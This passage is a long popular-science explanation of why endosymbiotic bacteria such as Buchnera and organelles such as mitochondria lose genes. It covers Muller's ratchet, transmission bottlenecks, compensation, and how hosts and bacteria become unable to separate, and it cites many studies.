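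Mirchandani's team found something similar in a clam from the Galápagos Rift whose bacteria get their energy from sulphur compounds. They sequenced bacterial DNA from the gill of a single clam with two methods designed to detect very rare variants. One method found 289 variants and the other found 668, but only 20 appeared in both. Using those 20, the team simulated many possible histories of the bacterial population to find the bottleneck size that best explained how common the variants were. They estimated a bottleneck of about eight genomes per host generation, with a plausible range of 1 to 17. In a related clam, other researchers counted about 400 bacteria on each egg, each with around ten copies of its genome.

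The difference matters a great deal for selection. With an effective population of 1,800, the mutation that costs 0.1 percent is about a tenth as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. With 15, it is 99 percent as likely. If the genetic estimates are right, competition among the bacteria inside one line of aphids does almost nothing to remove mild damage. (The estimate of about one million for *Buchnera* covers the bacteria in many aphids together.)

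### Moran's evidence

In 1996 the biologist Nancy Moran tested whether endosymbionts show signs of this process. Few of their genes had been sequenced, so she used every case she could find in GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, as she explains in the interview *Revisiting Moran 1996* (Sridhar, 2019). That gave her five groups, including *Buchnera* and *Wolbachia*. She compared their gene for 16S ribosomal RNA, a part of the machinery that builds proteins, with the same gene in free-living relatives. The gene had evolved faster in the endosymbionts.

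Speed alone does not show that the changes were harmful. For *Buchnera*, Moran could also use genes that encode proteins. In these genes, groups of three DNA letters each specify an amino acid, and several groups can specify the same one. GAA and GAG both specify glutamate, so a change from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged. A change from GAA to GTA replaces glutamate with valine and may make the protein work less well.

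Selection has little effect on silent changes but removes many of those that alter proteins. If selection becomes less effective, more protein-altering changes should survive, while the number of silent ones should stay about the same. Moran found that *Buchnera*'s faster evolution was concentrated in protein-altering changes, as expected if mildly harmful mutations had been spreading by chance.

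Adaptation to life inside an insect probably doesn't explain the faster evolution. An adapting bacterium might acquire many helpful mutations that alter proteins, but these would probably affect some kinds of gene much more than others, and later work found the faster evolution throughout the genomes of dozens of endosymbionts. Moran also considered whether selection had favoured particular DNA letters. That should have produced many silent changes, since these alter the DNA without changing the protein, but she found the opposite.

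Some population geneticists objected that Moran had not clearly separated Muller's ratchet from genetic drift, and she accepts the criticism in the interview. Drift can fix a harmful mutation even in a population that recombines, whereas the ratchet depends on the permanent loss of the best genomes. An excess of protein-altering changes suggests that harmful mutations have spread, but either process could have spread them.

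### Faster mutation or weaker selection?

In 2002 other researchers proposed that endosymbionts evolve quickly mainly because they mutate more often. The researchers thought neither the ratchet nor the spread of slightly harmful mutations could explain this fast evolution, although they did not rule out some weakening of selection.

Comparing silent and protein-altering changes helps to separate these explanations. More frequent mutation should raise both by about the same factor, while weaker selection should raise protein-altering changes more. *Genome-Wide Functional Divergence after the Symbiosis of Proteobacteria with Insects* compares two *Buchnera* genomes with each other, and *E. coli* with *Salmonella*, a free-living pair that it treats as having separated at about the same time as the *Buchnera* pair. Protein-altering changes were typically 5.1 times as numerous between the *Buchnera*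 genomes as between the free-living ones, and silent changes were 3.3 times as numerous.

If silent changes reflect only the mutation rate, faster mutation raised both kinds of change by a factor of about 3.3, and weaker selection raised the protein-altering ones by a further factor of about 1.5. Mutation would then be the larger cause. The calculation probably somewhat overstates its effect, because selection in fast-growing bacteria such as *E. coli* also acts weakly on silent changes, and losing that selection would increase silent changes in *Buchnera*. An error in the dates would matter less, since it would affect both kinds of change equally.

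Computer models predict that *Buchnera*'s proteins fold less efficiently than those of free-living bacteria. A high mutation rate alone would not necessarily cause this, because effective selection would still remove the mutations that make proteins fold badly.

Evidence from feather lice suggests that mutation, more than weak selection, explains why some endosymbionts evolve faster than others. Boyd and colleagues compared 297 genes that all their *Sodalis* endosymbionts had kept. The lineages that had changed most also had the lowest ratio of protein-altering to silent changes (R² = 0.81), the opposite of what weaker selection in those lineages would produce. They had also lost the most repair genes. The low ratios call for some caution, because selection takes time to remove mildly harmful mutations, so the ratio often falls as bacteria diverge. Boyd and colleagues suggest another possible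 reason for the low ratios, that the bacteria first adapted to their hosts through many protein changes and selection then mostly preserved the resulting proteins.

The evidence suggests that endosymbionts mutate faster and lose fewer of the resulting harmful mutations. These causes reinforce each other in Haigh's formula, because a higher rate of harmful mutation (*U*) leaves fewer undamaged genomes for selection to preserve.

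### Why a bottleneck can help as well as harm

Paul Baumann, the microbiologist who supplied many of Moran's sequences, at first doubted her conclusion that harmful mutations were building up in *Buchnera*, because its partnership with aphids seemed to work perfectly well. It may keep working partly because aphids with badly damaged bacteria leave fewer daughters. The bottleneck weakens selection inside each aphid but strengthens this selection among aphids.

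Suppose that 10 percent of a mother's bacteria carry a mutation that harms the aphid. If each daughter receives 1,800 independent bacteria, the share with the mutation will be close to 10 percent in nearly all of them, typically within a percentage point. The daughters are almost equally healthy, so selection among them is weak. If each daughter receives only ten bacteria, about 35 percent of the daughters receive no mutant bacteria, and about 7 percent receive three or more. With a single founder, nine daughters in ten would be free of the mutation, and all of the tenth daughter's bacteria would carry it.

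The variance in the daughters' shares of mutant bacteria, which measures how much those shares differ, is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the mother's share and *n* is the number of founders. It is 180 times as large with ten founders as with 1,800. Selection among the daughters therefore reduces the mutation's frequency about 180 times as fast with ten founders, if the harm to each aphid is proportional to its share of mutant bacteria.

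Aphid daughters that by chance receive many mutants are worse off, and some aphid lines will carry the mutation in all their bacteria. This can still be good for the aphid population as a whole if healthier lines replace the damaged ones. Such replacement works less well when the population is small, because a line's survival then also depends on chance. Selection among hosts also cannot remove a mutation that does not affect the host. In one version of their model, Lynch and colleagues assume that the bacterium's traits make no difference to its host and treat each host as an isolated island. The bacteria then evolve in the same way however many hosts there are.

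Theoretical studies have reached different conclusions about whether tight bottlenecks do more harm or good. *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes* reconciles their results for the genomes that cells carry outside the nucleus. In its model, a tight bottleneck increases the loss of helpful mutations while they are still rare. But mutation keeps producing new ones, and the bottleneck also strengthens selection among hosts, which spreads helpful mutations and holds back harmful ones. The bottleneck works best when only one parent passes on the genomes, as in aphids, because genomes from two parents then don't mix.

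The bacterial population also grows again after each bottleneck. *Random Genetic Drift and Selective Pressures Shaping the Blattabacterium Genome*, a study of a cockroach endosymbiont, argues that rapid growth restores much of the lost genetic variation, and that selection and physical limits on what can change have shaped the genome alongside drift. Boyd and colleagues suggest that endosymbionts might also reduce the bottleneck's effect by keeping several copies of their small genome in each cell. This would help only if the copies differed, and the estimate of eight genomes in the clam gives some reason to doubt that they do.

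### When each further mutation costs more

Haigh's formula treats every mutation as equally harmful, but a new mutation may do more harm in a bacterium that already has many. For example, a cell might tolerate one slightly unstable enzyme in a pathway but fail when a second enzyme in the same pathway becomes unstable. In the notation used for pairs of lost genes, this extra harm is a negative ε.

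Such interactions slow the ratchet as the damage builds up. With *N* = 10,000 and *U* = 0.1, the expected size of the best group is 0.45 when each mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, about 67 at 2 percent, and about 1,350 at 5 percent. The formula does not strictly apply when the effect changes from one mutation to the next, but these figures show the direction of the change. An endosymbiont could therefore deteriorate quickly at first and then more slowly, because selection removes the most damaged bacteria or the hosts that carry them. Allen and colleagues note that the ratchet does not have to stop entirely.

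Interactions can also go the other way, as they did for many of the genes that *Buchnera* lost together. Nobody knows which kind of interaction is more common among the small mutations that drive the ratchet.

### Proteins that help other proteins fold

An endosymbiont can also limit the harm from mutations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to work. A harmful mutation often makes this shape less stable, so the chain folds wrongly or sticks to other chains. *Buchnera* makes unusually large amounts of GroEL, a barrel-shaped protein that takes in unfolded chains and gives them a protected space to fold in.

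The idea that GroEL compensates for harmful mutations came from Liz Waters, who was working on similar proteins in plants. She pointed out to Moran that if mutations had made *Buchnera*'s proteins unstable, the bacterium might compensate by making more proteins that help others fold. According to Moran, later studies in plants, flies and bacteria have shown that high levels of these helpers can hide the effects of otherwise harmful amino acid changes.

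There is some evidence of a similar response in *Wolbachia*. In *Diversifying selection and host adaptation in two endosymbiont genomes*, Brownlie, Adamski and colleagues (2007) examined 591 genes in two strains, one from a fruit fly and one from a parasitic worm. In 101 genes in the fly strain and 60 in the worm strain, they found so many protein-altering changes that selection had probably favoured some of them. Several of these genes code for proteins that help others fold or break down damaged ones. Such genes were more common in the fly strain, which Brownlie and colleagues attribute to heat, because an insect's temperature can vary during the day and heat also makes proteins unfold. So changes in these genes do not show that a lineage is compensating for the ratchet.

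Even where GroEL does compensate, it may not slow the ratchet. By hiding a mutation's effects it lowers *s*, which makes the mutation harder for selection to remove. If GroEL halved the harm from each mutation in the population of 10 million, the expected size of the best group would fall from 454 to about 0.02, as if the mutation rate had doubled. The bacteria would be healthier for now, but they could accumulate more mutations and come to depend on a steady supply of GroEL. Allen and colleagues say that little is known about how such compensation affects the ratchet overall.

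### Endosymbionts that still exchange DNA

Recombination is the only process discussed here that can reverse a click of the ratchet, and some endosymbionts have kept it. *Recombination in Bacterial Genomes*, a review, describes repeated exchanges of DNA in *Arsenophonus* (which lives in aphids), a bacterium that lives in shipworms, and *Wolbachia*, the most closely studied case. It also reports indirect signs of recombination in *Buchnera*, but these probably date from its distant ancestors. Recombination is generally rarer in longer, more stable partnerships.

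An endosymbiont needs both the right enzymes and a partner with different DNA to benefit from recombination. Both *Wolbachia* strains that Brownlie and colleagues examined appear to have working sets of repair enzymes. But the strain that lives in a worm has little chance to benefit, because different strains do not occur together in the same worm.

The clam bacterium suggests that genetic exchange can help limit gene loss. Its bottleneck appears to be as tight as *Buchnera*'s, and it has lived in clams for an estimated 70 to 80 million years, yet its genome has about 1.2 million base pairs, nearly twice as many as the pea aphid's *Buchnera*. Mirchandani and colleagues think that the bacteria occasionally move between clams and recombine, which offsets the effect of the bottleneck. The genome may also be larger because a bacterium living on sulphur compounds needs more genes than one that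 mainly makes amino acids.

Moving between hosts could help even without recombination, because bacteria from different hosts would then compete with each other. In the version of Lynch and colleagues' model where the bacteria do not affect their hosts, movement raises the endosymbiont's effective population size from *K* to *K* + 2*Nm*. Here *K* is the number of bacteria per host, *N* is the number of hosts, and *m* is the chance that a host takes in a bacterium from elsewhere in one generation. With 1,000 bacteria in each of a million hosts, a chance of one in a thousand raises the effective population size from 1,000 to 3,000. Selection then removes harmful mutations more effectively, although it also favours variants that exploit the host.

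Recombination can also fail to stop harmful mutations from building up. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* includes simulations of a population of one billion gut bacteria with many very mildly harmful mutations. Recombination was 500 times as likely as mutation to restore a damaged DNA letter, which is generous because the highest estimate for any bacterium is below 50 times. The bacteria still deteriorated because each repair brought so small an advantage that repaired genomes could not spread as fast as new mutations accumulated.

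### Do old partnerships decay more slowly?

If selection grows stronger as damage builds up, old endosymbionts should evolve more slowly than young ones. Allen and colleagues tested this with *Riesia*, a bacterium that lives in human and chimpanzee lice and supplies them with vitamins that blood lacks.

Allen's team first had to estimate the partnership's age. Human head lice and pubic lice both carry *Riesia*, and their lineages separated roughly 13 million years ago, so the partnership must be at least that old. The closest relatives of these lice live on monkeys, and the two groups separated about 25 million years ago. The team sequenced the endosymbiont of one such relative, from red colobus monkeys in Uganda, and found that it was a different bacterium. *Riesia* therefore probably entered its hosts between 13 and 25 million years ago, which made the partnership the youngest of its kind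 known at the time.

The 16S gene differed by 12.9 percent between the *Riesia* of head lice and that of pubic lice. Both lineages had been changing since they separated, so each accounts for about half of the difference. The gene therefore evolved at 34 percent per 50 million years if the lineages split 9.4 million years ago, or 19 percent if they split 17.4 million years ago.

Allen and colleagues compared this rate with published figures for endosymbionts of aphids, ants, weevils, cockroaches and other insects, ten partnerships in all. Other young endosymbionts had also evolved quickly, at 3 percent or more per 50 million years. In partnerships older than about 100 million years, the rate levelled off at 1 to 2 percent. On logarithmic scales, age accounted for 78 percent of the variation in rates. Allen and colleagues conclude that selection probably becomes stronger over time and slows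 the ratchet.

Allen and colleagues also point out that young endosymbionts might instead evolve quickly because they happen to have smaller effective populations. Nobody had estimated those sizes for the endosymbionts in the comparison, so they could not test this. Weevils are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because they have had two groups of endosymbionts, one about 75 million years older than the other, and both evolve at roughly the same rate.

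The 78 percent may also overstate the effect of age because of how rates are calculated. A rate is the amount of genetic change divided by the time it took, which is usually close to the age of the partnership. If an estimated age is too low, the calculated rate will be too high, so dating errors alone can make young partnerships seem to change faster. In old lineages, the same DNA letter may have changed more than once, and a simple comparison misses the earlier changes and underestimates the rate. Allen and colleagues corrected for this in *Riesia*, but some of the studies they used had not done so fully. When they applied a simpler correction to *Riesia* as well, its rate was still 13 to 24 percent, far above that of the old endosymbionts.

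Boyd and colleagues found no clear link between age and the amount of genetic change in the feather louse endosymbionts they could date (R² = 0.18, *P* = 0.27). This is weak evidence against Allen's result, because all these partnerships were dated to the last few million years, too short a span to reveal a slowdown over 100 million years. The finding does show that endosymbionts of similar age can evolve at very different rates.

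The most serious problem is that failed lineages are missing from the sample. Suppose every endosymbiont evolves at its own constant rate, and those that decay fastest die out within 50 million years. Young partnerships would then include both fast and slow endosymbionts, while old ones would include only slow ones. The average rate would be lower in older partnerships even though no endosymbiont had slowed down.

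Such losses probably do happen. Feather lice began to diversify 15 or 24 million years ago, but the few cases where louse and endosymbiont lineages have split in parallel are all recent. Boyd and colleagues suggest that newer bacteria have replaced earlier ones often enough to erase evidence of older parallel splits. But if losses were the whole explanation, some of the young endosymbionts in Allen's comparison should have evolved as slowly as the old ones, and none did. That could be chance, because the comparison includes only a handful of young partnerships.

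Comparing early and late periods within a single lineage would avoid much of this problem. *Buchnera* did lose genes more slowly in the later period, but that may only be because it had few dispensable genes left.

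## Why have mitochondria lasted after losing most of their genes?

Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for about two billion years, roughly ten times as long as *Buchnera* has lived in aphids, and their DNA has far fewer genes than *Buchnera*'s. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 of the more than 1,100 proteins in a human mitochondrion. The genes for the rest are in the cell's nucleus, where recombination partly protects them from Muller's ratchet.

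### What can biologists infer about the ancestor?

All eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, descend from a common ancestor that lived about 1.5 to 2 billion years ago and already had mitochondria. Gene comparisons suggest that the mitochondria came from a relative of the Alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, and that the host was related to the Asgard archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Zachar and Boza (2020) point out in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* that no lineage survives from the stages before that ancestor. They also warn against guessing how the partnership began from how it works today, since its benefits and drawbacks have had a very long time to change.

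The ancestor's gene content is also uncertain. Gabaldón and Huynen (2007), in *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle*, drew family trees for genes from 144 species and looked for eukaryotic genes that branched together with those of Alphaproteobacteria. They found 1,026 such gene families with one tree-drawing method, and a second method supported 842 of them. These are minimum estimates, because the trees can't show genes that every eukaryote has lost or that have changed too much to recognise.

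Gabaldón and Huynen tested the method on *Reclinomonas americana*, a single-celled organism whose mitochondrial DNA encodes 67 proteins. The method recovered 72 percent of them with one tree-building method and 63 percent with both. If it missed the same proportion of other surviving genes, the ancestor had about 1,340 to 1,430 of these families, plus an unknown number that left no descendants.

*Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, similar figure for a different quantity. It estimates that the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes contained 1,438 proteins, with a plausible range of 842 to 1,868. The count includes proteins from any source, and most of the genes for these proteins were probably already in the nucleus. Only about 15 percent of the contributions from bacteria and archaea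 came from Alphaproteobacteria.

| Organism | Proteins encoded in mitochondrial DNA |
|---|---|
| Bacterial ancestor | probably thousands |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes | at least 69 |
| *Reclinomonas americana* | 67 |
| Humans and most other animals | 13 |
| Malaria parasite | 3 |
| *Giardia*, a gut parasite | none |

The estimate of 69 genes comes from *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024). It means that nearly all the reduction happened before the last common ancestor. No intermediate forms survive from that period, so biologists can compare only the later steps, from about 69 genes to each lineage's present number.

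### Loss, transfer and replacement

Some of the missing genes are gone from the cell altogether. Gabaldón and Huynen found that the bacterial proteins for building the cell envelope, the layers around a bacterium, had almost all disappeared. Other genes moved to the nucleus, where a working copy survived after the mitochondrion lost its own. In other cases, a host gene of different ancestry took over the lost gene's function.

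Butenko and colleagues count at least 16 separate moves of the gene *atp1* to the nucleus. The gene encodes part of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. A single nuclear gene has also replaced, at least 17 times, a set of four bacterial genes that help to finish cytochrome *c*, a protein used in respiration. In nearly all eukaryotes, an enzyme that resembles a virus's has replaced the bacterial enzyme that reads mitochondrial genes.

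A transferred gene can stop serving the mitochondrion. *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA*, a review, reports that about 800 human genes probably came from Alphaproteobacteria, but only about 200 of them encode proteins found in mitochondria. The rest seem to have taken on functions elsewhere in the cell.

Biologists disagree about why transferred genes spread through populations. A cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA but usually one nucleus, so keeping a gene in the nucleus saves energy. Butenko and colleagues accept this but doubt that most transfers were beneficial at first. If they had been, mitochondria should have lost genes steadily. But most major lineages have changed little in the last billion years, and losses seem to have come in bursts.

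One proposal is that the transfer of a mitochondrial gene starts with a duplicate in the nucleus that works slightly worse than the original. In a large population, selection keeps the mitochondrial copy and the duplicate disappears. In a small population with a high mitochondrial mutation rate, mutation can destroy the original in some individuals, and drift can spread their descendants through the population. Several genes may move this way before the population recovers, and selection then improves the nuclear versions. This would explain why genes moved to the nucleus in bursts, but nobody knows how large those ancient populations were.

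Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024), in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, give more weight to mutation. They argue that evolution can favour moving a gene to a place where it mutates less often because more descendants then keep a working copy, even though the move brings the individual no immediate benefit.

### Making the proteins outside

DNA from mitochondria gets into the nucleus fairly often, for example when a mitochondrion breaks down. To be useful there, a gene needs a nearby sequence that switches it on, and its protein usually needs a targeting signal, a short stretch of amino acids that directs it to the mitochondrion.

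The cell then reads the gene in the nucleus and builds the protein in the fluid outside it, where helper proteins may bind to the new protein and guide it to a mitochondrion. The protein passes through one channel in the outer membrane and another in the inner membrane. An enzyme inside cuts off the targeting signal, and the protein folds and joins its partners. Some proteins take other routes or have no recognisable signal.

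Once a mitochondrion can import proteins, it can lose a gene and keep that gene's function. Chen and colleagues trace about 70 percent of human mitochondrial proteins to proteins that were already in the mitochondria of the last common ancestor. Animals have since added many others, including some involved in immune responses and programmed cell death.

But the mitochondrion has little control over these functions. Gabaldón and Huynen describe how host proteins completely took over DNA copying, gene reading, division and regulation. The 13 proteins that human mitochondria still encode are all parts of the enzyme that makes ATP or of the respiratory chain, a series of protein complexes that pass electrons from food to oxygen and release energy for making ATP. So nuclear genes largely determine how many mitochondria a cell has and what they contain.

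### Why did any genes stay?

Mitochondria import more than a thousand proteins but still keep the equipment to make thirteen. One explanation is that some proteins are hard to import. Many of the proteins that mitochondria still encode sit inside a membrane, so they are strongly hydrophobic (they repel water). When researchers put genes for these proteins into the nucleus of human cells, most of the proteins went to the wrong membrane system, the endoplasmic reticulum.

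*A high copy suppressor screen identifies factors enhancing the allotopic production* reports that yeast cells can make the respiratory protein Cox2 from a nuclear gene, but only if at least one amino acid change makes part of the protein less hydrophobic. Butenko and colleagues note that the yeast strains rescued by moving genes to the nucleus all have some defects. The difficulty of importing hydrophobic proteins also doesn't explain why some mitochondria keep genes for proteins that mix well with water.

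The other main explanation is local control. The biochemist John Allen (2026) illustrates it in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* using chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. Like mitochondria, they descend from bacteria and have kept some genes. Suppose a cell had 100 chloroplasts, all their genes were in the nucleus, and one chloroplast ran short of a protein complex that passes electrons along. The nucleus could increase production, but it could not direct the extra protein to that chloroplast alone, so the other 99 would have too much. Unbalanced electron flow produces chemicals that damage the cell. A chloroplast with its own genes can correct a shortage without disturbing the others.

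Experiments on isolated pea chloroplasts support part of this. With no nucleus present, the chloroplasts made different proteins depending on the chemicals around them and on whether researchers had blocked electron flow. The evidence for mitochondria is weaker. Such chemicals affect protein production in mitochondria too, but Butenko and colleagues report that the mechanism is poorly understood and may differ even between mammals and yeast. Every mitochondrion known to use oxygen has kept some DNA, while several lineages that live without oxygen have lost their mitochondrial DNA, which favours local control.

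*Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies universal features shaping organelle gene retention* (Giannakis, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2022) tested several explanations for why some genes are kept, using 10,328 mitochondrial genomes and 5,176 genomes from chloroplasts and their relatives. It scored each gene by how many others a lineage had typically lost before losing that one, then looked for properties that predicted the score. Genes tended to stay longer if their proteins were more hydrophobic and if their DNA contained more of the letters G and C, which may make the DNA more stable.

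A model fitted to half of the mitochondrial genes predicted the scores of the other half with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A model fitted only to chloroplast genes did about as well on mitochondrial genes (0.65). Proteins at the centre of their complexes were also more likely to have kept their genes in the mitochondrion. This fits local control, since making a central protein can control the assembly of the whole complex. Both explanations have support, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

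These properties also explain little about why some species keep more genes than others. Veeraragavan and colleagues suggest that species with high and changing energy needs gain more from local control. Consistent with this, parasites, which live in steadier surroundings, tend to have fewer mitochondrial genes. But *Blastocystis*, a gut organism that lives without oxygen, has more than animals do, and some algae that face daily changes in light have very few.

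### What protects the remaining genes?

Each cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA, so one faulty copy does little harm. One mutation studied in mice impairs respiration in heart muscle cells only when more than 90 percent of the copies carry it. The normal copies protect the animal but also hide the mutation from selection.

The female germline, the line of cells that produces eggs, partly solves this problem. A mouse egg has about 200,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA. After fertilisation, the number per cell falls to hundreds or thousands in the cells that will form the next generation's eggs, then rises again. As in aphids, this bottleneck increases the differences among offspring, which makes selection more effective. Cells can also break down faulty mitochondria through autophagy, the process of recycling their own parts.

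Kremer, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, tested how these processes interact. They bred female mice with a faulty version of the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, which produced random mutations. They then bred out the faulty version so that the high mutation rate lasted only one generation. They also altered nuclear genes that affect the number of mitochondrial DNA copies or the recycling of mitochondria, and sequenced the mitochondrial DNA of 161 descendants in five groups of 31 to 34 mice.

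| Group | Median mutations per mouse | Ratio of protein-altering to silent mutations (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 37.5 | 0.40 |
| Fewer copies of mitochondrial DNA | 29.0 | 0.36 |
| More copies of mitochondrial DNA | 58.0 | 0.42 |
| Reduced general recycling | 74.0 | 0.47 |
| Reduced targeted removal of faulty mitochondria | 39.0 | 0.35 |

The ratio accounts for how many mutations of each kind are possible, so a value well below 1 suggests that selection has removed many protein-altering mutations. Mice with fewer copies had fewer mutations than the controls (*P* = 0.012), and mice with reduced general recycling had about twice as many (*P* = 0.000002). Kremer and colleagues conclude that a tighter bottleneck strengthens selection.

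The mutation counts alone do not establish this, because a tight bottleneck also removes rare mutations by chance, harmful or not. The ratio is better evidence of selection, but its median did not differ significantly from the control in any group. The experiment shows that copy number and recycling affect how many mutations reach the next generation, but it gives weaker evidence that they do so by changing the strength of selection.

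Nuclear genes also encode the enzymes that copy and repair mitochondrial DNA, so a mitochondrion does not lose its means of repair as *Buchnera* did. Repair works much better in some organisms than in others. Plants can use recombination to correct mutations, and their mitochondrial DNA often mutates more slowly than their nuclear DNA. In vertebrates, mitochondrial DNA often mutates about 20 times as fast as nuclear DNA. Human cells seem to destroy much of their damaged mitochondrial DNA instead of repairing it.

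### Can nuclear genes make up for the damage?

The proteins of the respiratory chain have to fit together, and the nucleus encodes many of them. If a mutation changes the shape of a mitochondrial protein, a change in a neighbouring protein encoded by the nucleus might restore the fit.

Weaver, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Signatures of Mitonuclear Coevolution in Mammals*, tested whether mitochondrial and nuclear genes evolve together in 58 mammal species. Where mitochondrial genes had evolved quickly, the nuclear genes for the rest of the respiratory machinery tended to have done so too (correlation 0.82). The correlation was only 0.25 for nuclear genes for breaking down sugar outside the mitochondrion, and close to zero for a respiratory complex whose genes are all in the nucleus. The two genomes therefore seem to evolve together where their proteins interact.

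However, Weaver and colleagues did not find that nuclear changes usually followed mitochondrial ones, or that signs of positive selection were most common where the proteins touch. Both patterns would be expected if nuclear genes were mainly compensating for damage. Beneficial or neutral changes in one genome could also have led to changes in the other.

Butterflies of the subfamily Miletinae provide better evidence of compensation. Their caterpillars eat other insects, and their mitochondrial genes have evolved unusually fast. *Disruption of mitonuclear coadaptation and compensatory evolution after an extreme dietary shift* reports that the nuclear genes that interact with them also evolved faster and often showed signs of positive selection, while comparable genes without mitochondrial partners did not. Compensation may matter most after a large disturbance like this.

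### How much damage builds up anyway?

At least one healthy person in 250 carries a disease-causing mutation in more than 10 percent of their mitochondrial DNA, according to Kremer and colleagues. Selection seems to remove severe mutations much better than mild ones. *Mitochondrial function in development and disease* describes mice that carried two mutations. One could completely disable a respiratory complex, and it disappeared within four generations. The other halved the activity of a different complex and persisted, although the mice had muscle and heart disease.

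A harmful mutation can even become more common. *Mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmy is modulated during oocyte development propagating mutation transmission* followed the heart muscle mutation mentioned above from 42 mothers to 1,167 offspring. When a mother had a low level of the mutation, her offspring tended to have a higher one, and selection acted against it only at levels above 90 percent.

Biologists disagree about how much harm has accumulated in mitochondrial DNA over evolutionary time. In animals, this DNA mutates quickly, rarely recombines and usually passes only through mothers, so many biologists expect mildly harmful changes to have spread. But in *Strong Purifying Selection in Transmission of Mammalian Mitochondrial DNA* (2008), Stewart, Freyer and colleagues found that protein-altering mutations disappeared rapidly from mouse lineages, leaving a pattern of mutations much like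 the one in human populations.

The mammal comparison also suggests that selection on mitochondrial genes remains effective. Mitochondrial proteins had changed 3.5 to 11.5 times as fast as their nuclear-encoded partners, but the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes was higher in most of the partner genes. Weak selection on mitochondrial genes should have produced the opposite pattern, so faster mutation probably explains most of the difference in rate.

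These findings do not rule out a slow decline. An experiment lasting a few generations can detect selection against mutations that disable a protein, but not the slow spread of the mild mutations that drive the ratchet. The risk must also differ between corals, whose mitochondrial DNA mutates very slowly, and mammals.

### The contrast with *Buchnera*

*Buchnera* still depends on hundreds of genes in a genome that almost never recombines. Mitochondria have far fewer genes exposed in this way.

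Haigh's formula gives a rough idea of the difference. With the values used earlier (*U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01), only about one genome in 22,000 is free of harmful mutations. If the genome has 1,000 equally vulnerable genes and all but 13 move to the nucleus, the mutation-free share rises to about 88 percent. Even if the remaining genes mutate 20 times as fast, the share is still about 7 percent. The formula ignores selection among hosts, but it shows how much a lineage can gain by keeping fewer genes.

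Mitochondria now live in nearly every eukaryote, but they have lost almost all of their independence. None could survive outside a cell, and they last only where the host still has a use for them. *Giardia* has reduced its mitochondria to structures with 59 known proteins. *Monocercomonoides exilis*, another single-celled eukaryote, appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether.

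## How do host and bacterium become unable to part?

Very few eukaryotes have lost their mitochondria, and an aphid that loses its *Buchnera* leaves few or no offspring. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call this commitment an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because a lineage that enters one can rarely get out. In their account, the host first gains a new diet, then comes to need the bacterium for more than food, and has to keep adapting as the bacterium's genome decays. The partners can end up in a dependency trap, unable to separate even if the partnership no longer benefits them.

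### How a host gets stuck

The initial gain can be very large. Insects that live on plant sap with the help of inherited bacteria include about 5,000 species of aphids, 13,000 of planthoppers and more than 20,000 of leafhoppers. Acquiring a bacterium does not guarantee such success, though. Moss bugs are about as old a group and have their own endosymbiont, but there are only about 24 species of them because they feed on certain mosses rather than the flowering plants and trees that spread across the globe.

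Aphids now need *Buchnera* even when they don't need its amino acids. Females that have lost their bacteria to heat or antibiotics produce few or no young, even on a diet with enough nutrients, and embryos without *Buchnera* usually stop developing. This dependence could have evolved through mutations that made steps in an embryo's development rely on *Buchnera*. Since practically every embryo contains *Buchnera*, such a mutation does no harm, and it can spread by chance or because it has some other benefit. After millions of years of such mutations, the embryo could no longer develop alone, and Bennett and Moran describe hosts in this state as addicted.

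Hosting bacteria may also have weakened the aphid's defences. Aphids lack several genes that other insects use against bacteria of *Buchnera*'s type, including those for an entire signalling pathway. *Buchnera* cells set off that pathway in other insects, so lacking it may have helped aphids tolerate them. Aphids are also susceptible to some bacterial infections while feeding or short of food. It isn't clear whether the immune genes disappeared before or after *Buchnera* arrived.

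Meanwhile the bacterium loses genes and accumulates harmful mutations, and selection favours hosts that make up for the damage. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the bacteria have lost most of their genes for building the cell envelope. The insects have genes for this work in their own genomes and express them heavily in the cells that house the bacteria. This help makes further losses less harmful, so the bacterium can lose more genes, and the host has to compensate for those too.

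Bennett and Moran support this argument by comparing endosymbionts with disease-causing bacteria that also live only in hosts. Hosts don't evolve to keep these pathogens alive, and the pathogens' genomes have shrunk much less. The comparison is suggestive, but most pathogens also have to infect new hosts, and that alone would preserve some genes that an inherited bacterium can do without.

The host's diet can also narrow. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on plants where the sap is probably richer than usual. Their *Buchnera* have lost pathways for making certain nutrients, so these aphids may now be unable to live on poorer sap. Bennett and Moran suggest that such restrictions could shrink host populations and sometimes lead to extinction. They also point out that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new host species must often have formed faster than old ones died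 out.

How a bacterium is inherited seems to matter more for genome decay than whether it lives inside cells. *Ishikawaella*, a bacterium of stinkbugs, lives outside its host's cells but passes only from mother to offspring, and its genome has decayed. *Verminephrobacter*, which lives in earthworms, comes from both parents and still takes up foreign DNA. Its genome has not shrunk, although the partnership is ancient.

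Few hosts have stopped depending on their bacteria. One subfamily of leafhoppers may have lost its endosymbionts when it switched from eating sap to eating soft leaf tissue. More often, a host with a failing bacterium acquires another one, which then begins to decay too.

### A single missing DNA letter

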